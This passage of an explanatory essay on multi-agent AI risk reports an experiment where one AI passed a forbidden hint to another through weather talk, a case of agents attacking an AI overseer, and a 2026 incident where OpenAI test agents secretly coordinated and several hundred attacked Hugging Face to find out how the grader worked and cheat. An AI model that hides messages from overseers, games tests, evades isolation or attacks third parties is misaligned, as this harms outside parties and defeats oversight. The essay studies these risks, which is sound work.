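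AIs can also pass each other information that people would miss. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which one AI gave investment advice. It knew bad news about Microsoft that it was not allowed to reveal, but it was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked about Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI understood the hint and changed its investment advice. The researchers set up the temptation, so the experiment shows that two models can communicate this way but doesn't measure how often they would.

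*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also includes a case study of agents that attacked an AI overseer though nobody had told them to. In all these cases, researchers had built the situation to see what would happen. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents began to cooperate even though their developer had tried to keep them apart.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, and several hundred then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers found when OpenAI later let them examine the records. Two were from METR,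 which tests AI for dangerous abilities, and one was from Redwood Research.

Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents already established on the shared message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined.

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power over anyone. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve as instructed, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face's computers to look for clues about how the automatic grader worked. They had also misunderstood how OpenAI graded the test and could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

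An AI classified the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get at the grader or learn about it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| To follow an assignment from another agent or share out the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

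The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

The agents cooperated more generously than those in the fishing games. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents benefiting from others' work without contributing. Many volunteers had little to lose, because they believed they had already spoiled their own chances. But at least one with a large remaining budget agreed to give it up after others urged it to.

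They also had trouble coordinating. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Others changed files that somebody else was using. After an agent impersonated another by mistake, some of them began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published keys for this during the period studied. Signatures provide a small part of what Yudkowsky imagined, since they prove who made a promise but not whether it is sincere. At least one agent also trusted a signature without checking it.

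Some agents objected to the attack, but such hesitation very rarely limited what the agents did. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One called it malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the rest. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the other agents for their consent. Ethical doubts stopped that plan.

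An agent that stays out of an attack protects nobody unless it warns someone or gets in the way. If each of the 700 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of giving an effective warning, the chance that none would give one would have been 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1,100. But the agents were far from independent. About 95 per cent were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They had the same kind of task and the same reason to cheat. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained its agents to work with others in some situations, which may explain why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily.

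The incident therefore can't show that AIs from rival companies, working for owners with opposed interests, would join forces. Payne's games suggest that even copies will fight if people give them opposing countries to lead. The incident does show that a thousand AIs can provide far fewer than a thousand separate checks, and that they can form a group without the kind of proof Yudkowsky described.

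Outside intervention did more to end the attack than the agents' doubts did. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators, probably because some external process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

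The investigation also used an AI to check other AIs. The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made many mistakes. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another company would have been more independent, though people would still have had to judge the quality of its reports.
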